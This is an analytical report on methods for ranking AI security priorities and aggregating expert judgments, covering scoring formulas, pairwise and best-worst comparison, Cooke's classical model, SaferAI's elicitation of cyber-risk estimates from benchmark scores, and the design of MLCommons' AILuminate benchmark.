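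The panel thus scored confidential computing about five times as important as the hub, but the formula divided its score by a number at least 440 times as large as the hub's. Differences in importance were therefore unlikely to change the outcome. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the eleven with the best cost-effectiveness also have the smallest denominators, which run from 3.8 to about 60. The next smallest is about 226.

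Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* sums up the two lists by saying that the most cost-effective priorities are foundational ones, such as shared resources, while the most important tend to need larger institutional action or deep technical research. This may be good advice, but a formula that divides by effort, scored on such a wide scale, will put low-effort projects first almost regardless of what the panel thinks of them.

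The hub's first place also depends on one person's rating. Its published figures fit only one set of twelve ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Their ordinary average is 2.75, below the middle of the scale. The single 5 accounts for 100 ÷ 12 = 8.3 of the hub's 8.75 importance points. If that rater had chosen 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

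According to Gekker and colleagues, the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. Readers can test this only indirectly, because the appendices omit the effort scale, the effort scores and the counts. If experts had scored effort from 1 to 5, a denominator of 1,700 would require at least 340 existing efforts on confidential computing, and the count would have been by far the most influential factor. The statement can be true only if the effort scale was also stretched, perhaps into the hundreds or thousands. For example, an average effort of 1,000 and one existing project would give a denominator of 2,000. A stretched scale seems the likelier explanation, given how the researchers treated importance, but it would mean that a second set of chosen values, this one unpublished, largely determined the ranking.

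Even a factor with little influence overall can change a project's rank. The first existing effort that researchers find cuts a project's score in half, while the twentieth cuts it by about 5%. If the researchers found no existing hub but missed one, the proposed hub's correct score would be about 1.15, and it would fall from first to third. They acknowledge that they could not see confidential work in industry and government, although they made informal inquiries to reduce this gap.

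*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar subject with a scoring rule that produces smaller gaps between items. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 rated some of 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The final score is the average importance multiplied by the average tractability, with no remapping. Confidential computing scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and the product of about 15.7 is 74% of the top score of 21.25. In the other ranking, its score is about 1% of the top score. Both groups of experts considered it important and difficult, so much of the difference comes from the scoring formulas.

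Small samples are still a problem under the gentler rule. The top area in the survey, forecasting how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people rated it. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

### Other ways to rank

A median would limit the effect of one enthusiastic rater, but all ten projects in the table have a median of 4, so they would all tie. Medians are more useful for sorting items into a few classes, as medical panels do when they judge treatments with the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. Panellists rate each treatment from 1 to 9, and it counts as appropriate if the median is 7 or higher and the panel does not disagree. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual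 cut-offs. In a panel of 14 to 16, disagreement means that at least five people rated the item from 1 to 3 and at least five rated it from 7 to 9. An organiser who only needs to know which tests to include could use a rule like this without ranking them.

Pairwise comparison doesn't use a rating scale. Each rater sees two items and says which is more important, so nobody has to decide what a 5 means or how much more it is worth than a 4. Analysts often convert the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength γ and sets the probability that raters prefer item *i* to item *j* at γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ). For example, raters should prefer an item with a strength of 3 to an item with a strength of 1 three times out of four.

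The ratings in the table give a rough idea of what such comparisons might have shown. Pairing each of the nine ratings of the deterrence strategy with each of the eleven ratings of confidential computing gives 99 pairs. Confidential computing is rated higher in 41 pairs, the deterrence strategy is rated higher in 28, and the two tie in 30. This rule would also reverse the published order of the two projects, although raters who had to choose between them might have answered differently.

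The main drawback of comparing projects in pairs is the number of questions. A list of 68 projects contains 68 × 67 ÷ 2 = 2,278 pairs, but organisers can ask about a sample because the model estimates the rest. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used a dataset with 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, or about 11 per argument. At that rate, 68 projects would need about 750 comparisons, or 53 for each of 14 participants, which is feasible in a workshop.

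Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. Raters see four items and pick the most and the least important. If the items are A, B, C and D, and a rater picks A as most important and D as least important, the answer gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as most important minus the percentage of times they chose it as least important.

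In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, and both methods used the same total number of answers. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. With fewer answers the gap was wider, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many answers as ratings needed. This may be partly because people use rating scales inconsistently. When the same worker rated the same term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

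The design that matched the rating scale used 1.5 sets of four per item, with two answers for each set. For 68 projects, that would mean 102 sets and 204 answers, or about 15 answers per workshop participant instead of 68 ratings each. It is uncertain whether the result applies to ranking projects, because most people know whether "good" is more positive than "okay", but a hardware specialist may have no idea how a deterrence strategy compares with a training hub. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also measured only whether rankings were repeatable, not whether they were correct.

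Methods based on comparison can show that one test is more useful than another, but not whether either is useful enough to include. If all forty candidate tests were poor, one would still come first. Ratings on a scale with clear descriptions can reveal that the tests are poor, so an organiser might use comparisons to order the list and a separate question to decide where to cut it off.

In the analytic hierarchy process, experts state how many times more important one criterion is than another, and the analyst turns these ratios into weights. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. The ratios fill a square matrix in which each reverse comparison is the reciprocal of the original, so if realism is 3 times as important as cost, cost is ⅓ as important as realism. The weights **w** solve *A***w** = λ**w**, where *A* is the matrix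 and λ its largest eigenvalue, and the analyst scales them to add up to 1. To combine several experts' judgments, the analyst takes the geometric mean of their ratios.

Suppose an expert comparing three qualities of a hacking test says that realism is 3 times as important as cost, and cost is 2 times as important as speed. Realism should then be 6 times as important as speed, and the weights are 67%, 22% and 11%. If the expert instead says that realism is only 2 times as important as speed, the answers are inconsistent, and the weights become 55%, 26% and 19%. The method measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which should not exceed 0.1. Ordinary ratings have no comparable check. In this example the ratio is about 0.12, so the organiser would ask the expert to review the answers.

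This process suits a short list of criteria better than a long list of projects, since 68 projects would require 2,278 ratios from each person. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), for instance, weighted ten criteria for judging simulated networks used in security training, with a language model in place of the experts. Expert comparisons also contributed to version 4 of CVSS, the common scoring system for the severity of software flaws. *DCI* (2026) used the process to weight nine signs that an open-source software component is trustworthy. Ten developers each made 72 comparisons, though 36 would have been enough under the reciprocal rule. The researchers call the weights provisional because so few people took part.

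A better rule cannot make up for too few raters. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used the scores that 91 experts gave to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They drew random samples of the experts, in different sizes, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. A typical sample of 15 experts reproduced 12 of the 20, compared with about 2 expected by chance. A typical sample of 55 reproduced 15, and adding more people made little difference. The experts answered yes, no or not sure, which counted as 1, 0 and 0.5, so no single answer could move an average by much. A panel of 14 whose 5s count as 100 would probably agree less well with a larger group.

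Inviting more people of the same kind would not remove the effect of whom the organisers choose. Gekker and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and say that this may have biased their sample. In the newborn health data, experts based in poorer countries gave higher scores than those in rich countries on all five criteria, by 7 to 24 points out of 100. Only 10 ideas appeared in the top 20 of both researchers and non-researchers. Some of that difference is probably due to chance because there were only 30 non-researchers, but fewer than half as many people attended the AI security workshop.

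## Linking test scores to harm, and weighting the experts

An organiser can use a ranked list to choose tests, but the list does not show how test scores relate to real harm. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles will not necessarily help criminals succeed 60% of the time, or even more often than before. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, have tried to link scores to harm by asking security experts to turn test results into probabilities.

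### From a solved puzzle to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, piloted the idea on one step of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks employees of a large company with targeted emails, installs malware, takes over more of the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers divided the scenario into six components: the number of groups that might try, the number of attempts per year, the probabilities of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the probability that a group creates and deploys working malware. They had to assume that the emails had already worked and that the group could use a language model without restrictions.

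The test results came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to assume it was the hardest puzzle a model could reliably solve and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model. As a starting point, they gave the experts an estimate of 25% for a group without a model, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

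The pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the material and makes an estimate alone, discusses everyone's estimates with the others, and then makes a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, but the participants talk to one another and don't have to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they understand the question the same way. In the pilot, they had seven and a half minutes per puzzle for the first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for the second.

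Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two of these seven for misunderstanding the question, which left five. On average, the experts thought the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they estimated 40% to 65%. The higher range is probably more relevant now, since Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 AI agents could find real vulnerabilities unaided.

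That range is wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. Their average second estimates were 28% and 27% for the easiest puzzle, but 42% and 28% for the next one, a 42-minute puzzle. Members of the first group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Members of the second group argued that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

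Both views are compatible with the same Cybench score, so more puzzles of this kind would not show which is right. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step, such as uplift studies. It is harder to say how much discussion contributed to the split. On the 42-minute puzzle, the gap was already about 16 points before anyone discussed it, although the groups had talked about the first puzzle by then. On the fourth puzzle, one expert went from 40% to 55% after seeing two colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. This expert may have heard a good argument or may just have followed the others.

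The experts also asked how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had to finish the malware. The scenario didn't specify either, so some experts were probably estimating the probability of slightly different events. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole attacks. Some later papers cite this study as Barrett et al., after another of its authors. It contains nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. A human panel worked on one of them, in which criminals enter a small company's network through a flaw in a public-facing application and hold its data to ransom. The researchers calculated the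 risk as follows:

expected yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Each estimate is conditional on the previous step having worked.

Because the estimate multiplies its factors together, small changes compound. If a model raises the probability of success at each of five steps from 50% to 60%, the probability that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the model also increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per successful attack by 20% each, the expected damage grows by a factor of 1.2⁸, or 4.3. Errors compound in the same way, so a panel that overestimates all eight factors by 20%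 will overestimate the expected damage more than fourfold.

In the pilot, each answer was a single probability. This time, the experts gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 40%, a range of 30% to 60%, and a confidence of 80%. The analysts then fit a curve with 80% of its probability inside that range. With 50% confidence in the same range, the curve would be much wider. The protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level, which is meant to reduce systematic errors in how sure they claim to be.

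This is a lot of work for the experts. The ransomware scenario has ten risk factors, and the panel had to assess each one for models at five levels of ability, defined by tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Each expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, totalling 200 numbers, and write a rationale for each estimate. A second round doubles the total. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on their own time, with an online workshop between the rounds led by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Murray and colleagues, the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts.

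The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert's estimate for a factor was only a third of the value without AI, which would mean that the model made criminals less effective. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran the study with language models and traced one persistent gap between the models' results and the human panel's to an ambiguous question, so some of the disagreement among the humans may also have been about wording.

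The researchers checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. This measure only compares the experts with one another, so an expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would do badly on it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

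### Three ways to average

Suppose three experts put the chance of a successful attack at 1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 18.7%, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 6.3%, and the median is 5%. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 10%, the model crosses it only when the estimates are combined using the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right and the aim is to calculate expected losses. It gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number. Here, the expert who said 50% accounts for 89% of the total. That is useful if that expert knows something the others don't, but harmful if they misread the question.

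The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors rather than by a few percentage points, because it treats the step from 1% to 5% like the step from 10% to 50%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other experts answer. The result also needs rescaling so that the chances of success and failure add up to 100%. If three experts estimate the chance of success at 1%, 5% and 50%, the geometric mean is 6.3%. The matching estimates for failure are 99%, 95% and 50%, with a geometric mean of 77.8%, so the two means add up to only 84.1%. Dividing 6.3 by 84.1 gives a rescaled chance of success of 7.5%. Another advantage of rescaling is that new evidence has the same effect whether it is applied before or after the organiser combines the experts' answers.

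The median protects against mistakes. When the pilot's experts first estimated the effect of the easiest puzzle, six answered between 25% and 35% and one answered 75%. The mean was 35% and the median 28%. After the discussion, the seventh expert changed the answer to 30%, and the mean fell to about 28%, while the median did not change. But the median ignores how far away the outliers are. In the earlier example, it would be 5% whether the most worried expert had said 6% or 99%. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for skewed distributions. This is a reasonable default, although a planner may care about the high end precisely when the distribution is skewed.

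Averaging the lower and upper bounds of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them considers likely. If one expert's range is 10% to 20% and another's is 60% to 70%, the result is 35% to 45%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, call this a frequent practice among unwary analysts. They report that ranges combined this way failed a test of statistical accuracy 18 times in 33 expert studies. An analyst can avoid the problem by averaging the experts' whole distributions, which in this example would leave one peak near 15% and another near 65%.

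When an attack has several steps, the order of averaging and multiplying also matters. If one expert gives each of five steps a 20% chance and another gives each an 80% chance, averaging first gives 50% per step and 3.1% for the whole attack. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging the results gives 16.4%. The ransomware study used the second method, repeatedly choosing one expert at random and drawing every factor from that person's answers. This avoids mixing an optimist's estimates with a pessimist's, and it gives all nine experts equal weight.

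### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Weighting experts equally is simple, but some may be much better than others at judging how much they know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that measures this ability and weights the experts accordingly. He calls it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing.

Besides the real questions, the experts answer some from their field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If an expert answers 20 questions and is perfectly calibrated, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

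The calibration score measures how far the actual counts are from these. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. With *N* questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where *sₖ* is the share of true answers that fell into bin *k* and *pₖ* is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. In other words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table shows what happens as an expert becomes more overconfident.

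| True answers in the four bins | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, *T* is 20.4. Being too cautious also lowers the score, but less steeply. An expert whose 90% ranges contained all 20 answers, with the answers split evenly between the two middle bins, would score 0.24.

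Experts could do well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. The score for the question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ), where *rₖ* is the fraction of the extended interval that bin *k* covers. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

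An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose Ann gives narrow ranges and has counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3. Ben gives wide ranges and has counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2. Carla's ranges are as narrow as Ann's, but her counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. With the information scores just calculated, the products are about 0.12 for Ann, 0.14 for Ben and 0.0002 for Carla. Ann's narrower ranges nearly make up for her poorer calibration, so she gets 46% of the weight and Ben gets 54%. Carla gets less than 0.1%.

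The last step is to remove experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. The analyst scores the weighted group as if it were one more expert and chooses the cut-off that gives the group the highest product. In practice, this often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight, which is awkward if the organisers invited a panel to hear many views.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

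Experts' ranges are worth checking. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 studies, and 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores gives better answers to the questions that matter.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies and in 32 of 33 later ones. But in both cases, the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favored performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the early comparison measured success by the product of calibration and information, which also determines the weights.

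A fairer test would use new questions. The true answers to a study's real questions rarely become available, so researchers hold back some of the known-answer questions instead. Clemen removed one question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. As Colson and Cooke recount, performance weights did better in 9 of his 14 studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

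Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the tosses come out half heads and half tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. That leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over 20 tosses, performance weights would appear to fit the results about 7,500 times worse than equal weights, although the two methods give identical forecasts when all the data are used.

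The example shows the direction of the bias, but real studies are less symmetrical, so the size of the bias in them is uncertain. Cooke also describes a study with eight experts and 23 known-answer questions in which one expert had 77% of the weight. Removing a single question could change that weight to anything from 41% to 100%. He uses this to show how unfair the test can be, but it also shows how much the weights depend on which questions the organisers ask.

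Performance weights tend to do better than equal weights in tests that hold back larger groups of questions. They did better in 45 of the 62 studies that Cooke discusses. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001.

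On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted groups had only about 75% of the equal-weighted groups' calibration but twice their information, and they scored higher overall because the measure multiplies the two. Averaging many experts tends to produce wide ranges, which miss the truth less often. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might well prefer a wide range that is usually right. In support of performance weighting, Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million test predictions, in which the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one 74% of the time. Those predictions reuse a limited set of questions in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but the result does not depend on multiplying two scores.

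Another objection is that most studies use too few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke's own calculations support part of this. He compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher score with five questions and a 14% chance with ten.

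Even 20 questions may contain less information than 20 independent ones. The formula treats them as independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If an unexpected event affects all of them, every expert will get many answers wrong for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations with 20 closely related questions, 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Carla's 20 questions counted as only ten, her score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.017.

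Related questions also weaken the tests that favour performance weights, because a random split puts questions affected by the same event in both halves. In Calleo's simulations, which tested the weights on entirely new questions, performance weights without a cut-off still had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights. The optimised cut-off brought little or no improvement. This suggests that giving weak experts less weight is better than removing them.

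### Known answers in AI security

An organiser could probably find enough questions about AI security with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz tested their language models by hiding the published success rates of 20 AI agents on Cybench, 23 on the CyberGym benchmark, and ten on each of three kinds of task in BountyBench. Human experts who hadn't seen the results could answer the same 73 questions.

However, these questions are closely related. If AI agents improved faster than the panel expected, most of the true answers would be near or above the top of everyone's range. Calleo shows that when the experts' errors on every pair of questions are correlated at 0.25 or more, no number of questions gives more information than about 15 independent ones.

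They also measure the wrong skill. The two groups in the malware pilot could have agreed on every Cybench score and still disagreed about what a score means for criminals. To test that judgement, an organiser needs questions about actual attacks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that the records are poor. Sources differ widely on the damage from the same kinds of incidents, and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it is also becoming harder to find attacks without it for comparison. For catastrophic attacks, there are no past cases to ask about.

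Uplift studies are probably the best source of results for scoring experts. Experts could predict how much a model helps novices with a particular task before the researchers publish the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes comparing such results with the estimates in risk models, and an organiser could use the same results to score the people who made the estimates. But one study gives only a few results, all from the same participants and often the same model, so collecting 20 reasonably independent ones would take many studies. By then, some of the results would concern models that attackers no longer use.

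Twenty known-answer questions with three values each would also require 60 more numbers from each expert, on top of the 200 per round that only nine of 43 agreed to provide. For now, the equal weights in the ransomware study seem reasonable. A shorter set of known-answer questions could still help organisers notice severe overconfidence, but it would miss some overconfident experts. By Cooke's calculation, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 on ten independent questions.

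## Consortium working groups that decide by consensus

The organisers of a panel can average or weight the answers when experts disagree, but a working group that decides by consensus has to resolve the disagreement, because a proposal goes ahead only when nobody keeps objecting to it. This is much stricter than a vote. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposed test, independently of the others. In a group of 20, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In a group of 100 it is 0.6%, even though about 95 members would have voted for the test. Real groups reach agreement more often because members persuade one another, let small objections go and reword proposals until everyone can accept them. Consensus can therefore affect how a criterion is worded as well as whether it is adopted.

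MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academic researchers that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI models. At the end of 2023 it set up a working group on AI safety, now called AI Risk & Reliability. The group's main product is AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers.

### Who made AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, reports that anyone could join the working group, but most participants were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led eight workstreams, and the group made design decisions, including the choice of hazards, by consensus. MLCommons contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

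According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page, the group is still open to volunteers, who need no previous experience or education, and meets for half an hour every Monday at 9 a.m. Pacific time. That is midnight or 1 a.m. in Singapore, home of the AI Verify Foundation, which helped develop AILuminate. It is hard to object without attending, so deciding by consensus probably gives more influence to people whose employers let them take part during working hours.

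MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. These organisations advance the common interests of an industry, whereas 501(c)(3) charities must serve a public purpose. Ghosh and colleagues report that the MLCommons board balances academia, small companies and large companies. That balance does not include governments, civil society or people whom an AI system might harm. Ghosh and colleagues list as limitations that the group held no public comment period and that it followed US cultural norms in writing a standard intended for worldwide use.

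Six MLCommons members used scores instead of consensus to choose the companies that would write the test prompts. They scored proposals on five criteria and took a weighted average, while another member managed the process without scoring. Three suppliers won contracts. Scoring makes sense here because money was at stake and losing bidders might have wanted an explanation.

### From thirteen hazards to twelve

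The list of hazards began with version 0.5, a trial release from April 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a few people drafted the list over ten weeks. The drafters took comments at the group's weekly meetings, interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group and reviewed more than 25 existing lists. More than 100 people typically attended the meetings. A group that large can hardly write a list together, so the drafters probably had more influence than the word "consensus" suggests.

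A hazard qualified if countries widely recognise the harm as illegal, or if it poses heightened risks to society or to individuals. Thirteen hazards qualified, and the group wrote tests for seven of them.

| Hazard | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 | Jailbreak Benchmark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, self-harm and suicide, weapons of mass destruction, sexual exploitation of children, other sex crimes, violent and nonviolent crimes | Tested | Tested | Tested |
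| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation | Deferred | Tested | Tested |
| Sexual content | Deferred | Tested, but optional | Tested |
| Specialized advice (financial, medical, legal) | Deferred | Tested, but optional | Excluded |
| Elections | Deferred | Merged into specialized advice | Excluded |
| Social bias | Not listed | Under study for later | Not tested |

For all six deferred hazards, whether an answer is harmful depends on facts or circumstances outside the prompt. An accusation is defamatory only if it is false, and sexual content may be what an adult product is meant to provide. Vidgen and colleagues limited the first tests to clear-cut prompts that didn't rely heavily on context, which probably explains why these six were deferred. Most of the seven hazards tested first involve acts that are serious crimes almost everywhere.

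The number fell from 13 to 12 because elections became part of specialized advice, and this merger changed what the test measures. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. Under the rules for specialized advice, annotators check only whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election can pass if it warns users to check the information. It is easier for a group to agree to require a disclaimer than to require accuracy, which would have meant agreeing on correct answers to legal, medical and electoral questions in many countries.

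Some definitions are narrow for a similar reason. Ghosh and colleagues describe their approach to differences between countries as "common-denominator". The hate category covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, but allows answers that demean people for their profession or political affiliation. Prostitution, which is legal in some countries, was among the sex-related crimes in version 0.5 but is not among the examples in version 1.0. The group also made the tests for sexual content and specialized advice optional, so anyone who applies the standard can skip either one if it isn't relevant to their product.

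The list doesn't include bias. Ghosh and colleagues call it a challenging hazard, and a separate workstream has narrowed it to stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings. The workstream plans to compare a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. This would be of little help to a risk manager worried about a biased lending system, but a narrow test is easier to agree on and can be extended later.

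Deadlines, cost and the difficulty of scoring answers automatically would have favoured the same clear-cut hazards, so consensus may not be the main cause of this pattern. But a group that needs everyone's agreement has an additional reason to choose items that nobody objects to, and to define the others in ways that draw fewer objections.

The group also avoided a dispute about weights by counting every hazard equally. The official test set contains 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, and the overall score is the share of all answers that break the rules, so tax advice without a disclaimer lowers the score as much as instructions for making nerve gas. Security practitioners may find the resulting weight on hacking strange. Hacking falls under cybercrime, one of six kinds of nonviolent crime in the standard. If the suppliers divided the prompts evenly among the six, cybercrime would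 account for about 167 of the 12,000 prompts, or 1.4% of the score.

### Grading against existing products

AILuminate turns the share of rule-breaking answers into one of five grades. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit of 0.1%, which no system came close to when Ghosh and colleagues set it. The other four depend on a ratio:

ratio = system's share of rule-breaking answers ÷ reference share

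The reference comes from "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The analysts take the two accessible systems with the best scores and use the worse score as the reference. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems get a grade of Good or better. The table shows what the grades would mean with a reference share of 2%, and how they would change if the reference improved to 1%.

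| Grade | Ratio | Rule-breaking answers, reference at 2% | Rule-breaking answers, reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A system that breaks the rules in 2% of its answers would drop from Good to Fair when the reference improved, even though its behaviour had not changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise expectations for everyone. A relative scale also gives developers a target that somebody has already reached. It cancels some of the automated judge's errors, because the judge tends to flag safe answers as unsafe for the reference systems too.

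A grade of Good means only that a system is about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download. With the reference at 2%, a system could give up to 359 rule-breaking answers to the 12,000 official prompts and still be graded Good. The analysts also set the reference separately for each hazard, so the standard is most lenient for the hazards where the small models do worst. Yet Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help nontechnical people decide whether to buy or release a system. A hospital making that decision needs to know whether 3% rule-breaking answers is too many for its patients, and it can't learn that from a comparison with other products.

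The group would have struggled to agree on a fixed limit by consensus, because any limit strict enough to matter would have failed some companies' products, and those companies could have objected. With a relative scale, the group could publish grades without first deciding how many harmful answers are tolerable.

### Why start with product safety

Ghosh and colleagues present AILuminate as an industry standard for the safety of AI products, but it tests only general-purpose chatbots, using one written prompt and one written answer per test. Version 1.0 leaves out long conversations, expert attackers, environmental damage and whether medical advice is correct. The lack of conversations is a serious omission, because Cisco researchers found that tests with one prompt and tests with several ranked 15 leading models differently (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn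 AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026).

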